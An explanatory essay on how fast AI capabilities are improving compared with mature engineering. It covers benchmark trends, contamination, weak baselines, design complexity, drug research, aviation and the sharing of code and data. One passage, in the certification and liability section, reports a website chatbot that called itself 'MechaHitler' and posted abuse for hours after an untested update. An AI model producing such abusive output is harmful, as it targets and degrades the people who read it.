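*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that shortens every human time by the same factor also shortens every horizon by that factor and leaves the growth rate the same.

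An error that grows with task length would change the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, its times for long tasks are too short relative to the others, and the true growth is faster than METR's figure.

Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, which may have made some of the growth before March 2025 look more impressive than it was. The best models had passed that range by then, so this can't account for the rapid growth since.

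### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids saturation differently, by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The method treats a benchmark's difficulty and a model's capability as unknowns on the same scale and predicts each score from the gap between them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the unknowns together by finding the values that best reproduce the actual scores. Zhu's capability measure, used for the price index, uses the same idea.

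Suppose model A scores 60% on an old benchmark and model B scores 95%. On a new, harder benchmark, B scores 20% and model C scores 60%. A and C have no test in common, but each can be compared with B. If *a* is 1 for both benchmarks, B is 2.5 units above A, and C is 1.8 units above B. C would score about 99% on the old benchmark, only four points more than B, although the gap in capability between B and C is nearly three quarters of the gap between A and B.

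The index therefore keeps rising after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as new ones overlap with the old. But its units depend on the formula, so a rise from 160 to 170 may not represent the same amount of improvement as a rise from 130 to 140.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI began using a Bayesian model to calculate the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. A Bayesian model starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows that range with the data, so it gives the probability that one AI model is better than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

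Five days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above Astra's previous record. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, five points is a little over four months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but warn that it is a single data point. Small gaps also need careful interpretation because Astra's score has moved from 166 to 169 since Lee first reported it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

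*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes a further problem. In a logistic formula like the one above, only a model with infinite capability would score 100%, so whoever fits the formula must replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones. With *a* equal to 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. The more perfect scores the leading models get, the more the choice of replacement affects their place on the index.

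A combined score also does not show differences between skills. Lee reports that when Astra led the index, it scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

### From higher scores to real progress

Someone who infers rapid progress from these curves relies on several steps:

1. Models score higher on benchmarks than they used to.
2. They do so because they are more able, not because they have seen the answers.
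3. Their ability extends beyond the kinds of question that AI companies train them on.
4. It also extends to work whose quality a computer can't check.

Hardly anyone disputes that scores have risen. The disagreement is over the other three.

Benchmark scores can rise without any gain in ability when test answers leak into a model's training data. Zhu found signs of this contamination in several benchmarks. A direct way to test for inflated scores is to write new questions by the same method as the old ones and check whether the gains also appear on the new questions.

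In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar tested dozens of existing models on 10,000 new photographs, which they collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the first guess dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models. A version of AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the top model from 82.9% to 72.2%.

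But accuracy still rose by 28.2 points from AlexNet to the top model on the new photographs, compared with 26.4 on the old ones. If researchers had fitted their models to the quirks of the old test set over the years, the newer models should have lost more accuracy on the new photographs than the older models did. Instead, they lost slightly less. Recht's team concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. When they selected photographs whose labels more people agreed on, the drop in accuracy disappeared.

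This is good evidence that progress on ImageNet was real, but it doesn't establish the same for language models. The ImageNet models were trained on a fixed set of photographs, whereas a language model may have been trained on the test questions themselves. METR keeps some of its tasks private to reduce this risk. Open problems in mathematics avoid it almost completely because there is no answer to leak, and Astra has already helped solve some long-standing ones.

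Lambert objects that popular benchmarks are "training goals" for the AI companies. They pay anything from thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical to the test questions, though they don't train on the questions themselves. A score that goes from near zero to near 100% in 18 months therefore shows that companies can solve the problems they concentrate on, not that models have become better at everything.

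All of this is consistent with progress. A learner who practises on the roads near the test centre still learns to drive, and a model that trains on thousands of programming problems still learns to program. The skill matters more the further it carries over to tasks the model wasn't prepared for. Lambert thinks skills sometimes carry over in this way, but that it is "messy to track". In 2025 Lambert also wrote that capabilities were continuing to improve but not accelerating, which METR's shorter doubling time now contradicts, at least for software. Lambert also doubted that ordinary users would benefit from a model that solves very abstract mathematics. That is harder to judge, but mathematicians clearly do benefit.

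Epoch AI analyzed whether AI capabilities have accelerated and found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

METR found evidence of the same gap, with performance dropping substantially when people judge all of a model's work instead of running automatic tests on it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that none of the models in METR's original study scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. Newsroom America reports that on newer tasks that call for judgment, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

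Models are improving at such work too, from a lower starting point. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI managed 2.5% of the projects when the test first came out, and that Claude Fable 5 managed 15.8% in July 2026. Part of the gain came from better software around the models, but leaked answers can't easily explain a sixfold rise on work that people judged by hand. The best AI still failed to match the professional on about five projects in six.

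### Testing models on an organisation's own work

One way to avoid artificial tasks is to give AI work that people already do. Epoch AI argued for this in an earlier article, which described an attempt to get the best AI agents to do routine tasks from a job. Epoch AI proposed repeating such trials regularly to see how the results change.

Hong's test of November 2026 applied this idea, but all six models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, so the result shows little about pace. When every model fails a test, as when every model passes, the result doesn't separate them. A model that failed might have fallen just short or far short, and might have improved enormously since the year before. Repeated tests with graded results would show the trend.

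Naam's comparison with data from inside AI companies comes closer to measuring pace. Naam finds that the gap between benchmark horizons and horizons on real work is widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's trend. A constant gap, even a 33-fold one, would not affect the growth rate, but if the gap keeps widening, benchmark growth will overstate the rate of practical progress as well as its level. Four months is a short period, however, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

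### Weak baselines in research papers

Academic researchers usually show progress by comparing a new method with an older one, called the baseline. The comparison is fair only if both get the same care. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach checked whether such comparisons were fair in research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users.

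"Are We Really Making Much Progress?" (2019) tested 18 neural-network recommendation methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Well-tuned simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned non-neural linear model. The original researchers had often tuned their own methods carefully but left the baselines at poor settings, or had compared their networks only with other weak networks.

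*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), by Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim, also found problems with reported progress in metric learning. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search for one bird finds others of the same species. Published results seemed to show large gains over methods from more than a decade earlier. But some of the newer papers used a stronger network than the work they compared their results with, and many used the test set to decide when to stop training.

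Musgrave's team gave every method the same network and output size, tuned each one with the same automated search, and kept the test images out of the tuning. Under these conditions, the newer methods were only marginally better than the old ones on photographs of birds, cars and products. Most of the apparent progress had come from stronger networks and uneven comparisons.

ImageNet's organisers scored every entry on the same hidden answers, and the gains held up on new photographs. In recommender systems, by contrast, research teams chose their own data, measures and baselines, and many of the reported gains did not hold up. Counting papers that report an improvement would therefore exaggerate progress, perhaps by a lot. The rise on FrontierMath is less affected by this problem, because 98% is a high score regardless of the baseline.

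### Benchmarks in mature engineering

Mature engineering fields have standard tests too. Since 1997 Euro NCAP, a European car-safety programme, has crashed new cars under fixed conditions and given them star ratings. It makes the tests harder from time to time as more cars earn the top rating, much as ML researchers replace a saturated benchmark. Aerodynamicists have held Drag Prediction Workshops since 2001, in which teams calculate the drag on the same aircraft shape and compare their results with wind-tunnel measurements. These workshops closely resemble an ML benchmark, but they test the engineers' software rather than their aircraft.

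Other engineering fields mostly lack a quick test of the whole product that anyone can repeat. A laboratory can run a new machine learning model on thousands of questions in an afternoon. Bridges differ in site, soil and traffic, so no two face quite the same task. Engineers who use a new kind of concrete may wait decades to learn whether it lasts longer than the old one.

Engineers also use improvements in ways that a single measure doesn't capture. If a new engine burns 10% less fuel, the manufacturer might use the saving to build a heavier aircraft with a quieter cabin and a longer range. Fuel use per passenger may then hardly change, even though the engine is better. AI companies also make trade-offs, such as between quality and speed, but they can publish a separate score for a model's slowest and most expensive setting.

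Progress is least visible in success rates when failure is already rare. If better design and maintenance cut fatal accidents from four to one per ten million flights, the share of flights without a fatal accident would rise from 99.99996% to 99.99999%. On a benchmark, both figures would round to 100%, and ML researchers would move on to a harder test. Yet the accident rate would have fallen by a factor of four, about as much as the winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell between 2010 and 2014.

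## Why mature engineering fields improve slowly

Imperfect measurement hides some of the progress in mature engineering, but probably not most of it. Battery and electricity prices are easy to measure, and by most estimates they fell far more slowly than AI prices. People often explain the difference by saying that the older fields are mature. "Mature" can mean that a field is old, that its engineers have settled on one basic design, or that its products are close to a physical limit. A field can be mature in one sense but not the others.

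### Age, settled designs and physical limits

A field's age is a poor guide to how many easy improvements remain. Engineers tend to make these early, which could slow a field as it gets older, but neural networks date from the 1950s and made their fastest progress after 2012.

The idea of a settled design comes from William Abernathy and James Utterback, who studied manufacturing in the 1970s. *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* sets out their account, in which firms new to a product area show a "fluid" pattern, with the product changing rapidly, then pass through a transitional stage to a "specific" pattern as the market develops. Clark (1985), in *Interaction of design hierarchies*, describes early production as flexible, labour-intensive and somewhat erratic. Later, particular designs become dominant, output grows, and everyone has a clearer idea of what counts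 as good performance. Around 1900, American buyers could choose between steam, electric and petrol cars, but thirty years later almost every new car had a petrol engine.

Once a product has a dominant design, research shifts from the product to the process of making it, which Murmann and Frenken (2006) describe as a central idea in this literature. Similarly, in a table that Cunningham reproduces from Bessant and Tidd, firms compete on how well the product works in the early "fluid" phase and on cost in the later "specific" phase. Ford kept the basic design of the Model T from 1908 to 1927 but cut its price from $850 to less than $300, so the car was still improving quickly in price even though it was mature in top speed.

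No amount of effort, however, can remove a physical limit. A wind turbine can't capture more than 59.3% of the energy in the wind that passes through it, since the air has to keep moving to make room for more. If a turbine already captures 45%, better blades can raise its output by at most a third. But a limit on one measure doesn't necessarily limit the others. The turbine's electricity could still become much cheaper, for example if the tower cost less to build.

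### S-curves

Engineers often draw the history of a technology as an S-curve. Performance rises slowly while inventors work out the basics, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. A common formula is:

*y*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

*L* is the ceiling, *k* sets how fast performance rises, and *m* is the time at which it reaches half the ceiling.

The formula is much better for describing the past than for predicting the future. Far below the ceiling, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential curve, so early data can be used to estimate *k* but provide very little information about *L*. Suppose two technologies start at a performance of 1 and have the same *k*, but their ceilings are 100 and 1,000. By the time unlimited exponential growth would have reached 5, they are at 4.8 and 5.0. Ordinary measurement error would hide that gap, although one technology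 will eventually be ten times as good as the other.

A field can also move from one S-curve to another. Propeller planes with piston engines were approaching their practical speed limit in the 1940s when jets replaced them. A few slow years may therefore mean that a field is near its ceiling, or only that the next design isn't ready yet.

Many slow fields still appear to be improving exponentially, rather than levelling off at the top of an S-curve. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* compares the records of many technologies and finds that exponential improvement is common. Information technologies improve faster, but their curves have the same general form. The main question is therefore why some technologies improve at lower rates than others over long periods, not why they level off.

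### How interacting parts slow improvement

One explanation is that changing one part of a machine often forces changes in others. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), James McNerney, J. Doyne Farmer, Sid Redner and Jessika Trancik turned this idea into a mathematical model. A technology has a number of parts, which can also be steps in a process, and each part has a cost. Engineers try to lower the total by repeating four steps:

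1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts that a change to it would affect, including the part itself. Their number is *d*.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of those parts.
4. Keep the new versions if together they cost less than the old ones. Otherwise, discard them all.

The paper counts a step such as "move a box across a room" as a part. A factory might replace the forklift that does this with a conveyor belt. If the belt blocks a doorway and the workers behind it need a new route, the belt is worthwhile only if it saves more than the new route costs.

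In the simplest case, a part affects nothing else (*d* = 1) and a random trial is equally likely to produce any cost between 0 and 1. A trial then has a 1 in 10 chance of beating a cost of 0.1, but only a 1 in 100 chance of beating 0.01. Each success halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. The average cost after *t* trials is 1/(1 + *t*).

When three parts always change together (*d* = 3) and each costs 0.1, a trial succeeds only if three random costs add up to less than 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3³/6, or about 1 in 220. If each part costs 0.01, the probability falls to about 1 in 220,000. A tenfold lower cost makes success 1,000 times rarer, compared with ten times rarer for the independent part.

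In the long run this gives a power law:

cost ∝ *t*^(−α), with α = 1/(γ*d*)

γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part, and equals 1 in the examples above. With γ = 1, the exponent α is 1 for the independent part and 1/3 for the group of three. After 1,000 times as many trials, cost falls 1,000-fold with an exponent of 1 and only 10-fold with an exponent of 1/3. For the group of three to achieve a 1,000-fold fall, engineers would need a billion times as many trials.

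An exponent of 1/3 is realistic. It means each doubling of trials cuts the cost by about 20%, which McNerney and colleagues note is common in industrial data on Wright's law.

The total number of parts doesn't affect the exponent. A machine with 10,000 parts that hardly interact should eventually improve with the same exponent as one with ten such parts, though its slow start lasts longer.

In real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. A part can get cheaper when engineers change it directly or when they change another part that affects it, so its progress depends on the easiest of these routes. The progress of the whole technology depends on the part whose easiest route is hardest. The paper calls the number of parts that must change together on that route the design complexity, *d**, and uses it in place of *d* in the formula. In one simulation, the worst part could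 improve only when four parts changed together, and the next worst only when two did. The worst part eventually made up most of the total cost, which then stayed flat for long periods between occasional sharp drops.

The model assumes that engineers try changes at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, though McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. It also assumes that the pattern of interactions never changes, whereas real engineers often redesign a product so that its parts interact less. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that this and similar models ignore the exchange between science and technology. These objections cast more doubt on the exact exponents than on the basic idea, because knowledgeable engineers also find it harder to improve several things at once than to improve one.

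### Evidence from patents

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the idea on 27 technologies whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. Mapping the interactions inside a jet engine takes many interviews with engineers, so they used patents instead. They took about 100 of the most-cited patents for each technology and counted how often six word stems appeared. These stems, including "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", often signal a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect.

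Aircraft patents had the highest count of these words, followed by electric power transmission patents, and CT scanner patents had the lowest. Technologies whose patents used fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so a linear fit on the inverse count accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. The correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random selections of about half the technologies.

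This is moderate evidence. Words such as "prevent" and "fail" may be common in aircraft patents partly because failures in flight kill people, so the count may measure danger as well as complexity. Basnet and Magee also had to leave out genome sequencing, one of the fastest-improving technologies, because the chemical formulas in its patents distorted the count.

Physics helps explain why some machines are more complex in this sense. Basnet and Magee draw on the work of Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. To transfer power efficiently, engineers have to match each part electrically or mechanically to the next, so a change in one affects the other. Chips process information at very low power, so their designers can deliberately mismatch the parts to keep them from disturbing one another. Powerful machines also produce heat and vibration in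 proportion to their power, and when weight is limited, one part often has to do several jobs.

A neural network's millions or billions of parameters work together to produce each answer, but engineers don't adjust them by hand. If a researcher changes the design of one layer, training readjusts all the parameters to suit it. An aircraft designer who changes the wing has no comparable procedure that redesigns the fuselage to match.

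Training doesn't remove every interaction. Talwalkar (2018), in *Toward the Jet Age of machine learning*, notes that a model's quality is highly sensitive to its hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, and that finding good ones takes a lot of work and computing. ML probably has an advantage in design complexity, but it is unclear how large.

### From trials to years

In the model, cost depends on the number of trials rather than on time, so the yearly rate of progress depends on how quickly trials accumulate as well as on the exponent α. If a field runs the same number of trials every year, its total after *T* years is proportional to *T*, and its cost falls at a fractional rate of α/*T* a year. With an exponent of 1/3, that rate is about 3.3% a year after ten years and 0.33% after a hundred. A field's age alone can therefore slow its progress, even if new trials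 are as good as earlier ones.

After the slow start, the length of a trial drops out of this formula. A field that runs trials 1,000 times as often as another reaches a much lower cost, but at the same age both improve at the same rate. Steady exponential progress requires the total number of trials to grow exponentially. If the total grows by *r* log points a year, cost falls by α*r* log points a year, the same relation that links Wright's law to Moore's law. With an exponent of 1/3 and a total that doubles every year, cost falls by 0.23 log points, or about 21%, a year.

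Short, cheap trials are valuable mainly because a field can run many more of them. An ML laboratory can double the number of experiments it runs by buying twice as many chips, while aircraft makers can't double the number of new airliners they develop each year.

### What one trial costs

Talwalkar reports that engineers at Google Brain used more than 250,000 GPU hours, worth about $200,000, on several hundred training runs for a system that translates between English and German. If there were 300 runs, each cost less than $700 and took about 830 GPU hours, or just over four days on eight chips.

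Trials in mature fields are on a different scale. The examples below come from recent decades:

| Trial | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One training run of a translation model (if there were 300 runs) | Days | Under $700 |
| A new drug | Years of human trials | $2.17 billion in research spending per new drug by 2010 |
| Boeing 787 airliner | 7½ years from launch to first paying passengers (2004–2011) | Tens of billions of dollars |
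| Two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia | More than 10 years each (2013–2024) | More than $30 billion for both |

The drug figure comes from Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* and includes the cost of all the drugs that failed.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Boeing's engineers ran thousands of small trials, in simulations and wind tunnels, before the 787 flew, and training a leading AI model now costs far more than $700. But ML researchers can try most ideas on small models first, and the results often carry over to large ones. Small tests are less useful for predicting whether a reactor will be finished on time.

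### Certification and liability

Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval for a new design and for any major change to it. Reactors need licences, and new drugs need evidence from human trials. These rules slow each attempt at improvement, and a failed attempt is more expensive because victims and customers can sue.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification, liability and interactions between parts can combine to slow improvement. Boeing wanted to fit larger, more efficient engines to an aircraft it had designed in the 1960s. The engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software that could push the nose down. Two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a single faulty sensor on each triggered the software. American regulators grounded the model for 20 months. In 2021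 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, most of it to airlines and victims' families.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes how a major website released an untested update to its chatbot in 2025. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company withdrew it briefly, then put it back into service. A developer that can recover this quickly from a public failure can try many more things than an aircraft maker can.

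Aviation would not necessarily have progressed faster without its regulators. Talwalkar argues that widespread commercial flight depended on large gains in safety, which came partly from better testing and the creation of national and international regulators. Without these gains, fewer people might have been willing to fly, leaving less money for new designs.

### Drug research

The pharmaceutical industry is the clearest case of a field becoming less productive as its tools improved. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about 100-fold. It halved every nine years, a decline of 0.077 log points a year. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

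Over the same period, many of the industry's tools became much cheaper or better. *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* lists DNA sequencing, computer-aided design and high-throughput screening, in which machines test large numbers of compounds. Drug research did not become far more productive as a result, which suggests that progress depends on more than the number of cheap trials.

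Scannell begins with the drug industry's past successes. When a patent expires, the drug stays just as effective but becomes much cheaper. Generic versions often cost about 10% of the branded price and now make up over 90% of American prescriptions. A new drug for the same illness has to be better than these cheap alternatives, so companies turn to diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

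For those diseases, companies lack good laboratory tests for predicting which drugs will work. Scannell uses the term "predictive validity" for how well a test's ranking of drugs matches their ranking in patients. Animal models of bacterial infection had high predictive validity and led to drugs that worked. Many cancer models have little, so a company can screen a huge number of compounds without learning which ones will help patients. Scannell argues that better tests are generally worth more than running tens or even hundreds of times as many.

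Higher ethical standards may also have slowed medical research. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors treated many patients as "experimental material", which may have been very productive but would horrify people today.

The measure has flaws, but they are unlikely to account for a 100-fold fall. It counts a minor drug the same as a vaccine that protects billions of people, and the absolute number of approvals never declined. Productivity has also risen modestly since 2010, partly because genetics has made it easier to find the right patients for drugs against rare diseases.

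Predictive validity also matters in machine learning. If benchmark scores poorly predict how well models do useful work, research teams can run millions of trials and still select the wrong models.

### Aviation and ML at the same age

Youth alone doesn't explain how fast ML has improved, because aviation seems to have improved more slowly in its early years, even with wartime funding. The Wright brothers' first flight, in 1903, had an airspeed of about 30 miles an hour, and by 1917 the fastest fighters flew at about 135. That is an increase of 0.11 log points a year, less than a third as fast as the winning error fell in the ImageNet contest. The comparison is rough because speed and error are different kinds of quantity.

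By 1958 jet airliners were cruising at around 570 miles an hour, and today's are no faster, for reasons that are partly physical and partly economic. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde flew twice as fast as sound, but it burned so much fuel and made so much noise that few airlines wanted it.

Nearly half a century passed between the first flight and widespread commercial aviation, because engineers first had to develop metal aircraft, turbine engines and stress testing. In 2018, Talwalkar used this history to argue that ML, like early flight, would need a new kind of engineering before it could transform industry. ChatGPT reached a mass market only four years later, so the analogy was a poor guide to how soon people would use ML, though it may be a better guide for uses where mistakes are dangerous.

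### Chips and early neural networks

Computer chips are evidence against the idea that settled designs or costly trials make progress slow. Chips improved exponentially for decades, even though chipmakers have used silicon transistors since the 1960s and each new generation of manufacturing takes years and billions of dollars to develop.

Weak interactions between their parts are one likely reason. Another is scaling, meaning the way performance changes with size. For decades, a smaller transistor was also a faster and cheaper one, so a single kind of change improved several things at once. Basnet and Magee include scaling in their equation for a technology's yearly rate of improvement:

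*K*_J = *A*_J · (1/*d*_J) · *K*

*K*_J is the rate at which technology J improves, *A*_J measures its scaling, *d*_J measures its interactions, and *K* is the growth of usable ideas across all of science and technology. *K* is the same for every technology, but two fields with access to the same science can still improve at very different rates because their scaling and interactions differ. For chips, good scaling and few interactions seem to have outweighed the cost of each trial.

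Neural networks improved slowly in the 1980s even though researchers could change their designs easily and no aviation-style regulator stood in the way. Part of the reason was intellectual fashion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites the decades in which the field sidelined neural networks as an example of researchers crowding around popular ideas. But if AlexNet's design would have looked familiar to LeCun in 1989, as Karpathy argues, shortages of computing power and data probably mattered at least as much, because they limited how many useful trials researchers could run.

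### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars use ML but must meet the standards of a mature engineering field. *AI as Normal Technology* compares them with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve in a loop, since a better system can practise in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely make large increases in the number of cars on the road at each step.

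The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, is not convinced that this is a fixed speed limit. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. If future AI systems learn at least as much from each hour of experience as people do, they won't need decades of data.

The developer of a self-driving car has to show that the car is safe, as well as teach it to drive. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car kills people at a rate of *p* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is roughly e^(−*pn*). To be 95% confident that the car's rate is below the human one, the developer needs about 3/*p* miles without a death, where *p* is now the human rate. That is 250 million miles, which would take a thousand cars five years if each drove 50,000 miles a year. Simulations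 and minor crashes, which are more common than deaths, provide evidence sooner, but only indirect evidence about deaths. A major change to the software could also make the earlier miles less relevant.

### The speed of invention and the speed of adoption

People may resist a technology even when there is evidence that it is safe. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers and still meet resistance. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials take years. They want researchers to study how far computer simulation and reforming regulators could shorten such delays.

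In an earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite about 50 uses of ML to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

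The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to buy a prediction tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It accepts that there are more barriers in industry, especially where companies would have to build robots and refit factories.

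These surveys show that individuals can adopt AI very quickly, but not how much of the work AI does or whether patients and clients are better off. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure, since a single short session can influence an important decision.

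Software engineering is a more recent test case, with few regulators and many enthusiastic adopters. In a 2026 note, Narayanan writes that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, but that they release software only moderately faster and it is still unclear how much users have gained. If so, even willing adopters need time to turn a new ability into better results.

Dan Williams, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that their best arguments show at most that the changes will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect. He thinks these arguments do not refute the claim about where AI is heading.

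The most important difference between machine learning and mature engineering is whether delays slow invention or only adoption. Hospitals that hesitate to use a language model slow its effects on medicine, but its developer can still train a better one next month. In drug research, the clinical trial is also the experiment that shows whether the idea works, so a slow trial delays invention as well. Machine learning faces the same constraint when its results depend on patients, roads or factories.

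## Open sharing of data, code and scores

Cheap experiments speed up a field most when every team can start from the best result so far. David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford University, argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that machine learning advances so quickly mainly because researchers share their work in a way that makes this possible. When he wrote the essay, in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, many people instead credited deep learning or the few companies that could afford to train very large models.

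### Donoho's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Researchers in some fields put their data online, publish code that other people can run again, and compete on tasks with a fixed score.
2. Where they do all of these things, anyone can repeat another team's experiment, or a modified version of it, within minutes of hearing about it.
3. Researchers then copy the best method, change something, publish the result and copy one another again, so scores rise quickly.
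4. Machine learning has adopted these practices more fully than any other field.
5. Its pace therefore owes more to sharing than to any single invention, including deep learning.

Donoho calls the ability to repeat experiments almost at once "frictionless reproducibility". "Friction" means human effort, not computing time. A training run may still take days, but ideally a single line of code fetches the data and the program.

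The older standard was reproducibility in principle. Researchers published some of their code and data and described the rest in the paper, so that a careful reader could eventually get roughly the same result. In practice, readers kept running into undocumented steps and decisions. Donoho thinks this made experienced researchers sceptical of almost everyone else's results.

Open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change, removes only some of the effort of repeating an experiment. Researchers also need the data, the settings, the order of the steps and the right version of every program. Containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, made repeating experiments much easier, but they matured long after the open-source movement began. Even sharing everything won't lead to rapid progress unless other researchers care about the result and are working on the same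 question.

Benjamin Recht, who helped retest the ImageNet models on new photographs, largely agrees with Donoho. In *metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) calls frictionless reproducibility "the primary driver of machine learning progress". Recht also endorses a reader's remark that machine learning papers have become advertisements for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Anyone who doubts a paper can run the proposed code and decide whether to keep it. Recht thinks this practice has served the field better than formal statistical tests, and the only new norm Recht wants for researchers is more openness about code, data and models.

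### From AlexNet to the next winner

AlexNet shows how one team can build on another's work. The Toronto team published its paper in December 2012 and released its code for running such networks on graphics processors. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University then rebuilt the network and trained it on the same ImageNet photographs, which took about 12 days on one processor. Their single network had an error rate of 18.1%, closely matching the 18.2% the Toronto team had reported for one of its own.

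Zeiler and Fergus next made pictures of the patterns that each layer responded to. The first layer picked up very fine and very coarse detail but little in between. They reduced the image patches it processed from 11 pixels across to 7 and halved the spacing between them. The error fell to 16.5%. Averaging six networks lowered it to 14.8%, compared with 16.4% for AlexNet. Zeiler's company, Clarifai, won the 2013 ImageNet contest with an error of 11.7%.

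Because the photographs and scoring rule were shared, an error rate of 16.5% was clearly an improvement on 18.2%. But Zeiler and Fergus had to rebuild the network themselves, so this was not frictionless reproducibility in Donoho's sense.

In 2024, the researcher Keller Jordan started a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone can download the record holder's code, change a few lines and submit a faster version. The starting program, by Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes, and by January 2025 the record was under three minutes. One of the improvements was Muon, a new way of updating a model's parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model thousands of times larger.

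### The common task method

Competing on shared data is much older than deep learning. In the late 1950s Bill Highleyman, an engineer at Bell Labs, collected handwritten characters and shared them with other researchers, who tested their own methods on them. In 1969 John Pierce, also of Bell Labs, complained that most people in speech recognition behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". The American government made comparing methods on shared data routine in the 1980s, after years of doubt about whether research on speech and language was making progress.

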